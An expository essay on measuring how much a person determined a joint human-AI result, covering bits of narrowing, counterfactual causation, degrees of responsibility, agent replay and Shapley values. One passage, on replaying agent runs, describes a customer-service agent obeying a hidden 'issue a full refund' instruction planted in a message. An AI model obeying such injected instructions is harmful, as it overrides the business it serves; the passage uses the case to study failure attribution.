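# Measuring how much of a joint human-AI result the human determined

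## What does it mean to say that a person determined part of a result?

People now produce many texts, decisions and pieces of software with AI systems. For example, a lawyer edits a contract that a language model drafted, or a programmer approves code that an AI agent wrote. Attribution here means working out how much of the result is due to the person. Teachers face this problem when they grade essays, and courts face it when somebody claims copyright in an AI-generated picture. Researchers have proposed measures that draw on the philosophy of causation, game theory, information theory and the study of authorship, and these can give very different numbers for the same piece of work. Much of the disagreement arises because the question has several meanings.

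A mixed workflow is a process in which a person and an AI system each take steps that can affect the same result. The outcome is the feature of the result that somebody wants to explain, such as which supplier a company chose or which words a report contains. A decision share is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how much of an outcome one party determined.

### The manager and the supplier

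Suppose a manager needs a new packaging supplier and hands the search to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. The agent finds forty candidates and narrows them to three, and the manager picks one. The agent then drafts a 1,000-word report explaining the choice, and the manager rewrites 100 of those words.

The manager's share of this result was 10% if we count words and 100% if we count final choices, since she made the only one. We could also measure how far each party narrowed the set of possible results, which requires a unit.

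A bit is the uncertainty removed by learning how a fair coin landed. Two coins can land in four equally likely ways, which is two bits of uncertainty. In general, n equally likely possibilities have log₂ n bits of uncertainty, which is the number of times n must be halved to reach one. Forty equally likely suppliers have log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, and three have log₂ 3 = 1.58. The agent removed 3.74 bits by cutting the list from forty suppliers to three, and the manager removed the last 1.58 by picking one, so she did about 30% of the narrowing.

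That figure depends on every candidate being equally likely at the start. When the chances are unequal, the right quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For example, a bent coin might land heads nine times in ten. Seeing heads, the expected result, removes only 0.15 bits of uncertainty, while seeing tails removes 3.32. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.47 bits, less than half the 1 bit from a fair coin. A manager who nearly always takes the first name on a shortlist is similarly predictable, so her share of the narrowing would be well under 30%.

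Economists have used similar accounting to divide labour between humans and AI. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats a task as a quantity of entropy, assigns to the AI system the part it removes, and takes the human's working time to be proportional to the rest. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, so a bit removed by the AI system counts the same as a bit removed by the human. This is doubtful in the supplier example, because ruling out thirty-seven firms on price and delivery time is a different job from judging which of the remaining three the company could work with for five years.

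### Five meanings of "how much"

The manager's 10%, 30% and 100% are all arithmetically correct. They seem to conflict because "how much was the human?" can refer to effort, provenance, causal influence, control, or credit and blame.

Effort is the time and labour that each party put in. It is easy to log but a poor guide to the rest. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026), a philosophical paper on authorship, argues that neither the amount of manual work, the origin of the first idea, nor the final say can settle who the author is. Someone may write dozens of prompts, regenerate the image each time and select the version to keep, yet still choose mostly among possibilities the system supplied. Cao's test is whether the person's reasons shaped how the work developed, which includes the capacity to reject the system's default direction. On that view, the manager's 100% of the final choice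 deserves some suspicion, because somebody else chose her options.

Provenance is the record of who physically produced each part of a result, and it can differ greatly from influence. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes two students who show this. One types every word of an essay, but the AI proposed the thesis and restructured the main paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and has the model do the typing. Measuring by provenance would give the first student more credit than the second, even though the second had more influence on the result.

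Causal influence is the difference that a party's steps made to the outcome. Kim and colleagues tried to measure a version of it in 638 logs of real conversations with chatbots, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Their system uses a language model to break each conversation into small checkable requirements (such as "include a rest stop after lunch" for a day in New York) and to trace each requirement back to the messages that introduced or prompted it. Humans accounted for 75–89% of the shaping of goals, while the models accounted for 96–99% of the execution. The share credited to the person therefore depends heavily on whether one measures who set the requirements or who carried them out.

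Control is the ability to change the result, whether or not the person uses it. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on human-computer interaction, uses this sense when it defines the distribution of agency by who holds decision-making authority. The manager had control because she could have rejected all three firms and ordered a new search, even if she never thought of doing so. A supervisor who signs a good draft without reading it can also have complete control over the result without having influenced it.

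Feeling in control of a result is different from having determined it. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of artists working with AI, measures felt agency by asking people about it, on the grounds that the feeling does not reliably match what a person contributed and cannot be calculated from the division of labour. Kim and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment with ten participants, whose ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale when they saw an analysis of their own conversations. The sample is very small, but a shift that large is a reason not to measure a person's decision share by asking them.

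The credit or blame a person gets for a result can differ from how much of it they determined. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human told an AI to hack bank accounts or an AI told a human to, and the recipient obeyed. Participants blamed the human more than the AI in both cases.

### Counterfactuals and the chain of steps

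Of the five, causal influence needs the most conceptual tools. The basic one is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one step had been different and the rest had followed from that change. The philosopher David Lewis thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference", measured against what would have happened without it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). People seem to reason this way even without a theory. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports an experiment in which participants watched two balls collide and judged whether the collision had sent one of them through a gate. Eye-tracking showed that they followed the path the ball would have taken without the collision. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies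 the same idea to software agents, evaluating an agent's contribution by how the outcome would change if that agent had acted differently.

To work out such claims in a process with several steps, one writes the process down as a structural causal model. This is a set of variables together with a set of equations that state how each variable depends on the ones immediately before it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it directly. For the supplier, in words, the equations are these:

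1. The shortlist depends on the forty candidates and on the agent's way of sorting them.
2. The choice depends on the shortlist and on the manager's priorities.
3. The draft depends on the choice and on the agent's way of writing.
4. The report depends on the draft and on the manager's edits.

We evaluate a counterfactual by replacing one variable's equation with a fixed value, leaving the other equations alone and recomputing. Suppose the manager wants the cheapest firm that can deliver within two weeks, which on this shortlist is Birch. To see what would have happened if she had picked Cobalt, we replace line 2 with "the choice is Cobalt". The draft and the report change, but the shortlist doesn't, because it came earlier. Now we restore line 2 and change the shortlist instead, replacing the agent's third firm with Dorn, which the agent had ranked fourth. Dorn is cheaper than Birch and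 just as fast, so line 2 yields Dorn. The manager still makes the choice herself, with the same priorities, but she chooses a different supplier.

The arrow from the AI's suggestions to the person's later choices makes her contribution harder to measure. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) includes this arrow in its model of a human-in-the-loop system, where an AI model decides alone when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees the original data and the model's output, and both have arrows into the reviewer's judgement. The manager is in a weaker position than that reviewer, since she sees the output but never the other thirty-seven firms. Her contribution can't be measured by adding up the steps she took, because the AI's suggestions partly determined what she did in them.

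An AI can influence a user without recommending anything. Kim and colleagues examined by hand thirty requirements that users had created and found that the AI's influence most often (60%) came from delivering a draft or other material, which gave the user an idea for something to add or change. The manager's 100 rewritten words are probably similar, since she typed them herself but was reacting to things she objected to in the agent's draft.

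How strongly an AI's output influences a person's choice has to be judged from evidence, which varies with the setting. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions as a team, only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the AI responses. The AI's influence seems very strong there, though following it was sensible, because the humans alone got little more than a third of the answers right and the teams got 81.7%. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker influence. In that study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, shown either in random order or in an order set by ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their selections were. But everyone could still see all 150 items, whereas the supplier agent removed thirty-seven of its forty. The study also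 measured average popularity and variety, so the order could have changed which titles people chose without changing those averages.

Whoever builds a causal model decides what to include in it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, point out that one event can cause another in one model and fail to cause it in a closely related one. They consider this an advantage, because the dispute then becomes which model better represents the case. The supplier model above leaves out the manager's instructions. Suppose she had told the agent to ignore any firm more than 200 miles away, and that this condition alone cut the forty firms to twelve. The agent's own judgement then only cut twelve to three. Her instruction removed 1.74 bits, the agent 2, and her pick 1.58, so she accounts for 3.32 of the 5.32 bits. Adding her instruction to the model raises her share from 30% to 62%.

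### Which outcome, which baseline, which unit

Anyone measuring a person's share of a result must first choose the outcome to explain, the baseline that replaces a party's contribution when one imagines it removed, and the unit to count. Researchers who explain the predictions of machine-learning models have met nearly the same problem. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods all simulate removing an input, and differ only in how they remove it, which behaviour of the model they examine and how they summarise the effect. Recombining these choices produced more than sixty further methods, and measures of human contribution could multiply just as easily.

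The outcome matters because explanations involve a comparison. As Miller puts it, people usually ask why something happened instead of something else. The company chose Birch rather than Cobalt because the manager, who had both in front of her, picked Birch. It chose Birch rather than Dorn because the agent left Dorn out. The explanation for "the choice of supplier" therefore depends on which alternative Birch is compared with.

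The choice of baseline can distort the answer just as much, and people often leave it unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was leaving the shop empty-handed, but not if it was paying for the same cake. In the manager's case, suppose that Birch was also the agent's first-ranked firm. The manager's measured influence then depends on what would replace her decision, even though her actions stay the same. If the agent's top firm wins by default, the company still gets Birch, so her influence on the choice is 0. If a random draw among the three firms replaces her decision, the company gets a different firm two times in three, so her influence is 2/3. If no contract goes ahead without her, the outcome changes every time, so her influence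 is 1.

The human's share can be counted in words, hours, decisions, requirements or bits, and different units can give different results even for the same data. In the chat logs that Kim and colleagues studied, models created 47% of the individual requirements in data analysis, yet they rarely shaped the overall objective of a conversation. The AI's share is larger when the unit is finer. Studies that count who made which decision in agent sessions have the same problem.

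A suitable unit may not always exist. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a genetics paper first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But when one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick can't show how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin held that the same is true of any single event whose causes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. The words of the manager's report are at least roughly like bricks. The choice of Birch is more like the wall built by a mortar mixer and a bricklayer, because the effect of her priorities depended on the shortlist and vice versa.

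## Would the result have been different without the person?

An obvious way to test whether the manager determined the choice of Birch is to ask whether the company would still have chosen Birch without her decision. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which a step caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for that step. Such a step is pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome. The test works when nobody else could have produced the same result. It fails in cases of backup and agreement, which are both common when people work with AI systems.

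As an example of backup, suppose the contract with Birch needs a signature and the manager signs it. Had she refused, the contract would have gone to her deputy, who signs everything. The company would have had its contract either way, so by the but-for test her signature did not cause it. The deputy did not cause it either, since he never saw the contract. Under this test, then, no human caused the contract, even though the manager signed it.

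Suppose a radiologist and an AI model read the same scan separately and both find it suspicious. The hospital recalls a patient if either of them sees something suspicious, so it would have recalled this patient without the radiologist, and also without the AI. By the but-for test, neither caused the recall. If the hospital had required both to agree, the test would have counted both as causes, although the radiologist would have done exactly the same work. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses a similar case in which two assassins shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, but Beckers considers both clearly responsible for it.

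### Testing with the backup switched off

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by running it under altered circumstances. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition, which in plain terms has four requirements:

1. The step and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, a way of fixing some of the other variables, under which changing the step changes the outcome.
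3. Under that contingency, if the step stays as it was, the outcome still happens. It must also survive putting any variable on the path from the step to the outcome back to its actual value.
4. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If the manager sneezed while signing, the sneeze is not part of the cause.

To test whether the manager's signature is a cause, we hold the deputy's signature at its actual value, absent. The contract then goes through if she signs and fails if she doesn't, so her signature is a cause. The deputy's presence in the office meets the second requirement, because the contract would have depended on him if she had refused. It fails the third because his signature lies on the path from his presence to the contract, and once we return that signature to its actual value, there is no contract. In the hospital case, we suppose that the AI saw nothing. The recall then depends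 on the radiologist's reading, so her reading is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the AI's.

These verdicts depend on which version of the definition is used. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. The manager is still a cause, but the radiologist alone no longer is, because the AI did see something, and only the two readings together count as the cause. Beckers prefers a descendant of the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The radiologist's reading was enough for a recall by itself, so it counts as a cause under this test. Halpern concedes he knows no convincing way to show that one definition is right, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

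*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a much stricter standard, under which someone is responsible only if they had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. The manager had no such strategy because her deputy could sign, and the deputy had none once the manager had signed, so by this standard nobody is responsible if the contract turns out badly.

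### Degrees of responsibility

The Halpern-Pearl definition gives a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern turn it into a number by counting how far the actual situation was from one in which the step would have been pivotal. A step that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0, and any other step has

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the step pivotal.

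Their example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority could have reversed the result alone, so N = 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before a given voter could reverse the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote were 1,001–0, each voter's degree would be 1/501. Those who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

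A programmer who must approve AI-written code before it goes live could have stopped the code by withholding her approval, so N = 0 and her degree is 1, whether she studied the code for an hour or clicked "approve" without opening it. To find out whether her review mattered, we have to change a different variable by replacing her review with automatic approval. If she found nothing wrong, the code goes live in both cases, so her review made no difference even though her approval was pivotal.

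Suppose instead that she is one of five reviewers who decide by majority, that the other four are AI models, and that all five vote in favour. Two of the models would have to switch before her vote mattered, so her degree is 1/3. But if the four models are copies that always vote alike, and we rule out contingencies in which they disagree, her vote can never change the result because the copies always outvote her, and her degree is 0. The voting record is the same in both cases, so calculating her degree also requires knowing whether the models can vote differently from each other.

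Even the simple case of the deputy has two possible answers. If we hold his signature at "absent", we change nothing that actually happened, so N = 0 and the manager's degree is 1. But that contingency is strange, because a man who signs everything leaves the contract in front of him unsigned. If we refuse to consider it, we must suppose that he was away that day, which is one change, so her degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same pair of numbers for two people who throw rocks at a bottle when one rock arrives first. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that takes into account how normal a contingency is, but somebody still has to judge what is normal.

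These degrees need not add up to one, so they are not decision shares. In the 6–5 election, the degrees of the six majority voters add up to 6, and in the 11–0 election the total is 11/6. If the company would have had no code without the AI's draft, the draft and the programmer's approval each have a degree of 1. The next section explains the Shapley value, which divides a result into parts that add up to one.

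The degree of responsibility also assumes that all the facts are known. When they are not, Chockler and Halpern use a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The manager might have thought it 80% likely that her deputy would sign in her place (a degree of responsibility of 1/2) and 20% likely that the contract would lapse (a degree of 1). Her degree of blame for a bad contract is then 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A court may care more about what she ought to have believed, which can give a very different number.

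### Comparing a mixed workflow with a human working alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin compare whole policies instead of single steps. They define a policy's blameworthiness as how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with a reference policy, or 0 if it doesn't raise it. For example, if a hospital misdiagnoses 8% of scans when an AI model screens them and 5% when doctors read them all, the blameworthiness of AI screening is 0.03. They then multiply this by a factor of at most 1, to allow for the money or time the policy saves. A factor of 0.5 would reduce the 0.03 to 0.015. They give no rule for setting the factor, and neither of their case studies uses it. A policy that reduces errors scores 0, so the measure can't be used to assign credit.

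In their first case study, two people had graded letters by 13- and 14-year-olds on whether computers benefit society, each giving a score from 1 to 6. The researchers replaced one grader with GPT-4, added its score to the remaining person's, and compared the total with the original grade. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.478, which they subtracted from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. An agreement score is not a probability, so this isn't the quantity they had defined. The calculation also treats the original human grades as correct, so every disagreement counts against the system that includes GPT-4.

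The other study used 5,863 chest X-rays, labelled as normal or showing pneumonia. A weak neural network diagnosed the cases it was confident about and flagged the rest for a doctor. A stronger neural network stood in for the doctor. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are right with the share of pneumonia cases found. The score was 0.896 when the stronger network read every X-ray and 0.831 in the combined system. The researchers take this drop as the degree of blameworthiness, though again a drop in F1 score is not the same as a rise in the probability of error.

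They also assign responsibility for individual errors. An error is avoidable if the human working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. Here are the rules and the numbers of errors in the X-ray study.

| Would the human alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (avoidable) | Not part of the rule | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |
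| Yes (inevitable) | Yes | The human | 2 |
| Yes (inevitable) | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |

The bottom row reflects a norm about what the AI ought to have done, not a causal claim. In those 83 cases the "doctor" would have made the same mistake, so asking for help would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin acknowledge this but still hold the AI responsible, because they think a responsible AI system should always consider whether human help could reduce the risk of error. That may be a good rule for designing hospital software, but more than half of the 156 errors they attribute to the AI and its designers depend on it.

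The rule for avoidable errors also has a gap. It assumes that the human would have got the case right if the AI had asked. But a doctor who would have been right alone might change her diagnosis after seeing the AI's tentative one. Asking for help would then cause the error. The X-ray study can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because its "doctor" was an image classifier.

### Effects that pass through the other party's reactions

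In a long session, the person and the AI keep reacting to each other, so a single early step can change everything that follows. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin leave such sequences to future research, but a group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems has worked on them for several years.

An agent's degree of responsibility for each mistake can fall when it makes more of them. Suppose an agent makes two errors, either of which would have ruined the result. Each error becomes pivotal only if we remove the other, so each has a degree of 1/2, whereas a single error would have had a degree of 1. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue that a good measure should consider how many causes an agent takes part in and whether the agent can manipulate its own score. The degree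 of responsibility is also hard to compute because there are many combinations of changes to examine. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) look for the causes with a tree search, of the kind that game-playing programs use, and then apply Chockler and Halpern's formula.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, ask how much of the effect of one party's step goes through the other party. Their example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the clinician accepted it and the patient died, but the patient would have survived if the AI had recommended E. The clinician may have distrusted E and overridden it with something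 else that worked, so the difference in outcome doesn't show that E is the better treatment.

To separate these explanations, they compare three versions of events:

- In the actual version, the AI recommends C.
- In the alternative version, the AI recommends E and everybody reacts naturally.
- In the hybrid version, the AI does everything it actually did, including recommending C, but the clinician acts as she would have in the alternative version.

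The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the hybrid version and the actual one. If the clinician would have overridden E with a treatment that worked, she uses that treatment in the hybrid version too and the patient lives, so the whole effect went through her. If she would have accepted E, she also accepts C in the hybrid version and the patient dies, so none of the effect went through her.

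The researchers tested this in a simulator where the AI chooses among eight treatments and the patient has to survive for twenty rounds or go home earlier. They gave the AI and the clinician slightly different information about how well the drugs work, and varied how far the clinician trusted the AI. From simulated patients who died, they collected 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. At a trust level of 0.6 out of 1, close to 40% of the AI actions among these had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, meaning that a different recommendation would often have saved the patient largely because of how the clinician responded to it. The effect fell to 0 when the clinician trusted the AI completely, as it should if she never overrides it. An older method that compares only two versions of events still gave a positive figure in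 that case.

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), the group then split up the effect of a single decision. In their example, a clinician follows the AI's advice at step 10 and the treatment fails. Overriding the AI and giving drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation would have had an 82% chance of success. The change in the patient's condition accounted for 54.4% of that 82%, and how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards accounted for the other 45.6%. They suggest that the clinician could be expected to foresee the effect on the patient but perhaps not the AI's later responses, which would leave her with 73.5% of the blame. That figure, too, depends on a norm about what a clinician should be able to predict.

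In both studies the clinician was a computed policy whose reactions the researchers could look up, but they still could not calculate what would have happened to a particular patient without an assumption that no data can confirm. For example, say treatments A and B each save half of all patients, and a patient has died on A. If the same people survive on either treatment, B would not have helped. If B saves exactly the people who die on A, it would certainly have saved this patient. The survival rates are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which is true. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume, roughly, that luck that helps under one treatment never hurts under another. Their sepsis results changed little when they varied the details of this assumption, but in a simpler test where they knew the true answers, getting it wrong could cause large errors. A more cautious approach, discussed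 later in connection with AI suggestions, is to calculate only upper and lower limits for the single case.

### Running the session again

A more direct method, counterfactual replay, is possible with software agents. Researchers restore the agent to a saved state, change one step, and let it continue to see what happens. They have developed this method mainly to find out why agents fail.

A single rerun proves little because a language model may respond differently to the same input. An agent that failed might have succeeded on another try without help. To account for this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore the state before a chosen step, substitute a new action and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they then do the same with the agent's original action. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the original, the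 new action's effect is 60 percentage points.

Replay can also mislead about which step mattered. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with the hidden instruction "issue a full refund", decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. If we rerun the agent from the harmless step where it looked up the order, it will sometimes refuse the refund, because it also makes the later decision again. Looking up the order then seems to have caused the refund. To avoid this, Shah picks the latest step at which deciding again still changes the result. This rule found the right step in a small artificial example with a known answer.

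The saved state must also be complete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools fail at random, and ran a fixed program from each. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed a problem. But they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that as well removed every divergence.

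Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, which reproduces the original run, from replay that only reproduces the same distribution of results. Often only the second kind is possible with commercial models. *RippleCP* (2026) reruns coding agents from saved checkpoints but could not control the models' randomness, and the difference between two runs could change sign from one pair to the next. Averaging over many reruns can show how much a step raised the chance of an outcome, but not what would have happened in a particular run without that step.

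In a mixed workflow, replay can measure part of the person's influence. For example, the manager told the agent to ignore firms more than 200 miles away. We could restore the agent to the moment before she gave that instruction and run the search a hundred times with it and a hundred times without. If Birch reached the shortlist 90 times with the instruction and 30 times without, the instruction raised Birch's chances of being shortlisted by 60 percentage points. We have to start from before she gave it because, if we only deleted it from the transcript afterwards, the agent would still be working with files affected by the instruction. Some steps also can't be undone, such as an email that the agent has already sent to a supplier.

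When the manager's turn comes again, she has a shortlist she didn't see the first time, and nobody can restore her to the state she was in that morning. Replaying her recorded answer, "Birch", makes no sense if Birch isn't on the new list. We could ask her today, but she knows how the contract turned out. We could ask other managers to choose in her place, but we would then learn how managers in general choose.

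We could also simulate the person. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, do something like this to measure how much effort people hand over to AI tools. They record the steps someone takes with a tool, use a language model to work out the steps needed without it, and calculate the share saved. Someone who takes 8 steps instead of 12 has a score of 1/3. In a study of 40 programmers, the average was 0.451 for those with one hour to finish a task and 0.308 for those with four, which fits the expectation that people rely more on tools under time pressure. Human judges rated over 85% of a sample of the simulated steps as plausible. But the method deliberately simulates an average user, and a plausible step may not be the one this particular person would have taken.

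Replay is therefore much better at measuring the effect of a person's last instruction than of her first. After the last instruction, only the AI acts, and we can rerun it as often as we like. Much of the first instruction's effect may come through her later decisions, and we can only guess what those would have been without it.

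## Can the influence be divided into shares that add up to one?

A company dividing a bonus between a manager and the team running its AI agent needs shares that add up to one. Degrees of responsibility may not add up to one, but game theory has a standard way to calculate shares that do, starting from a table of what every combination of parties would have achieved.

Suppose the company grades its supplier reports from 0 to 100 and finds these scores:

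| Who works on the report | Quality |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| The manager alone | 40 |
| The AI agent alone | 60 |
| Both | 80 |

Removing the manager lowers the score from 80 to 60, so by that test she contributed 20 points, or 25% of the total. But if she had started the report and the agent had joined later, she would have contributed the first 40 points, or 50%.

Neither method gives shares that add up to the report's score of 80. Removing the agent lowers the score by 40 points and removing the human lowers it by 20, which accounts for only 60. If each is credited as though they went first, the human gets 40 and the agent gets 60, for a total of 100. The totals don't match the score because the human's and the agent's abilities overlap by 20 points. Either of them can check the prices, for example, but the report gains from that only once.

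### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. The manager adds 40 points if she comes first and 20 if she comes second, so her Shapley value is 30, or 37.5% of the total. The agent adds 60 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 50, or 62.5%.

For any number of parties, let v(S) be the score that a group S achieves. The Shapley value of party i is

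φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of parties, |S| is the number of members of S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole result.
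- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a party that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two scores, such as accuracy and clarity, each party's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

Shapley's own list had only three axioms, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* shows, because his version of efficiency already covered null players. The shares total 100% because the efficiency axiom requires it, so the total is no evidence that influence comes in portions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defines the amount the parties divide as the full group's result minus the result with no party. Here the result with nobody is 0, but that depends on what "nobody" means.

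We can derive the manager's 30 points from the axioms by splitting the table into three simpler ones. In the first, she is worth 40 points whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent is worth 60 points whatever she does. The third contains only the overlap, a loss of 20 points that occurs when both take part. She gets all 40 points from the first table, where the agent is a null player, and none of the 60 from the second, where she is the null player. Since the loss in the third table occurs only when both take part, they split it equally by symmetry, and her share is −10. By linearity, her total is 40 + 0 − 10 = 30 points.

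Dividing the overlap equally is one convention among several. We could instead divide it in proportion to what each party achieves alone. The manager would then lose 8 points and the agent 12, leaving her with 32 points, or a 40% share. We could also give some orders more weight than others, which produces a family of rules that *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) traces to Robert Weber. For example, if the manager can only edit an existing draft, the agent always comes first and the manager's share is 25%.

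Filling in the table can take a lot of work, because two parties need 4 rows and ten need 1,024. When the parties are all software, researchers can run each combination. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines its table this way for three language-model agents that work together on medical questions, with a rubric to score each subset of agents. The row for "the manager alone" is harder to fill in, because somebody has to write the report without the agent, and the manager can't write it afresh after she has seen the agent's version.

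### Indispensable and dispensable partners

The Shapley value also discards information that the company may need. Here are two more possible sets of scores:

| | Each needs the other | Either would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The manager alone | 0 | 80 |
| The AI agent alone | 0 | 80 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of removing the manager | 80 | 0 |
| Gain from adding her first | 0 | 80 |
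| Her Shapley value | 40 (50%) | 40 (50%) |

When the manager leaves, the company loses the whole report if each party needs the other, and nothing if either would do. Her share is 50% in both cases because it averages what she adds by joining first and by joining second, which is 0 and 80 when both are needed and 80 and 0 when either would do. *What Is a Skill Worth?* says that redundant players split the value they duplicate and complementary players are rewarded for the synergy they unlock. Both treatments are sensible, but nobody who sees only the 50% can tell which case it describes. The degree of responsibility distinguishes them, because it is 1 for each party when both are needed and 1/2 when either would do. Reporting both what is lost when she leaves and what she adds by joining first would too.

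The shares also depend on how we count the parties. If the agent consists of two programs, a drafter and a fact-checker, and the report needs both of them and the manager, her share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the developer divides the same work among ten programs, all of them necessary, it falls to 1/11, though she does the same work as before.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, illustrate the same problem with an example of three firms that each dump a different toxin in a river. Any one of the toxins would have killed all the fish, so each firm has a third of the causal contribution. Then one firm buys another's business and dumps both toxins. If shares are counted by firm, each of the two remaining firms now has half. Braham and van Hees find this odd because the river contains the same toxins as before, so they count actions instead, which gives the larger firm two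 thirds. Counting actions would keep the manager's share from shrinking when a developer renames one program as ten, but it would not settle whether her approval of a report is one action or one for each paragraph.

### The case against apportioning

Lewontin's example of the bricks and mortar was part of his attack on analysis of variance, a statistical technique. Geneticists had seen that they couldn't say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes, so they asked instead how much of the variation in height across a population was associated with variation in genes. In Lewontin's view, this replaces the original question with a different one, whose answer depends on which genes and environments are common at the time.

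The supplier reports show how large the effect can be. Suppose every report fits the first table (0, 40, 60 and 80) and the manager works on a random half of them. If the agent also works on a random half, the manager's involvement explains 26% of the variance, the usual statistical measure of variation. If the agent works on 99% of them, her involvement explains 80%. Her share rises because the agent's involvement now varies too little to explain much, although neither of them has become better or worse at writing reports. Removing a source of variation can also increase the variance. If the company now banned the agent, the variance would rise from 128 to 400, because the manager makes more difference when she works without it.

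Lewontin allowed one exception, for effects that simply add. If the manager and the agent together scored 100, she would add 40 points with or without the agent, and every method so far would give her 40%. The three medical agents meet this condition by design, because they work on separate subproblems and the workflow combines their answers without interaction. A manager who picks from an agent's shortlist doesn't meet it. When effects don't simply add, Lewontin thought researchers should study the complete table of what each genotype produces in each environment. The four-row quality table is a small version of that.

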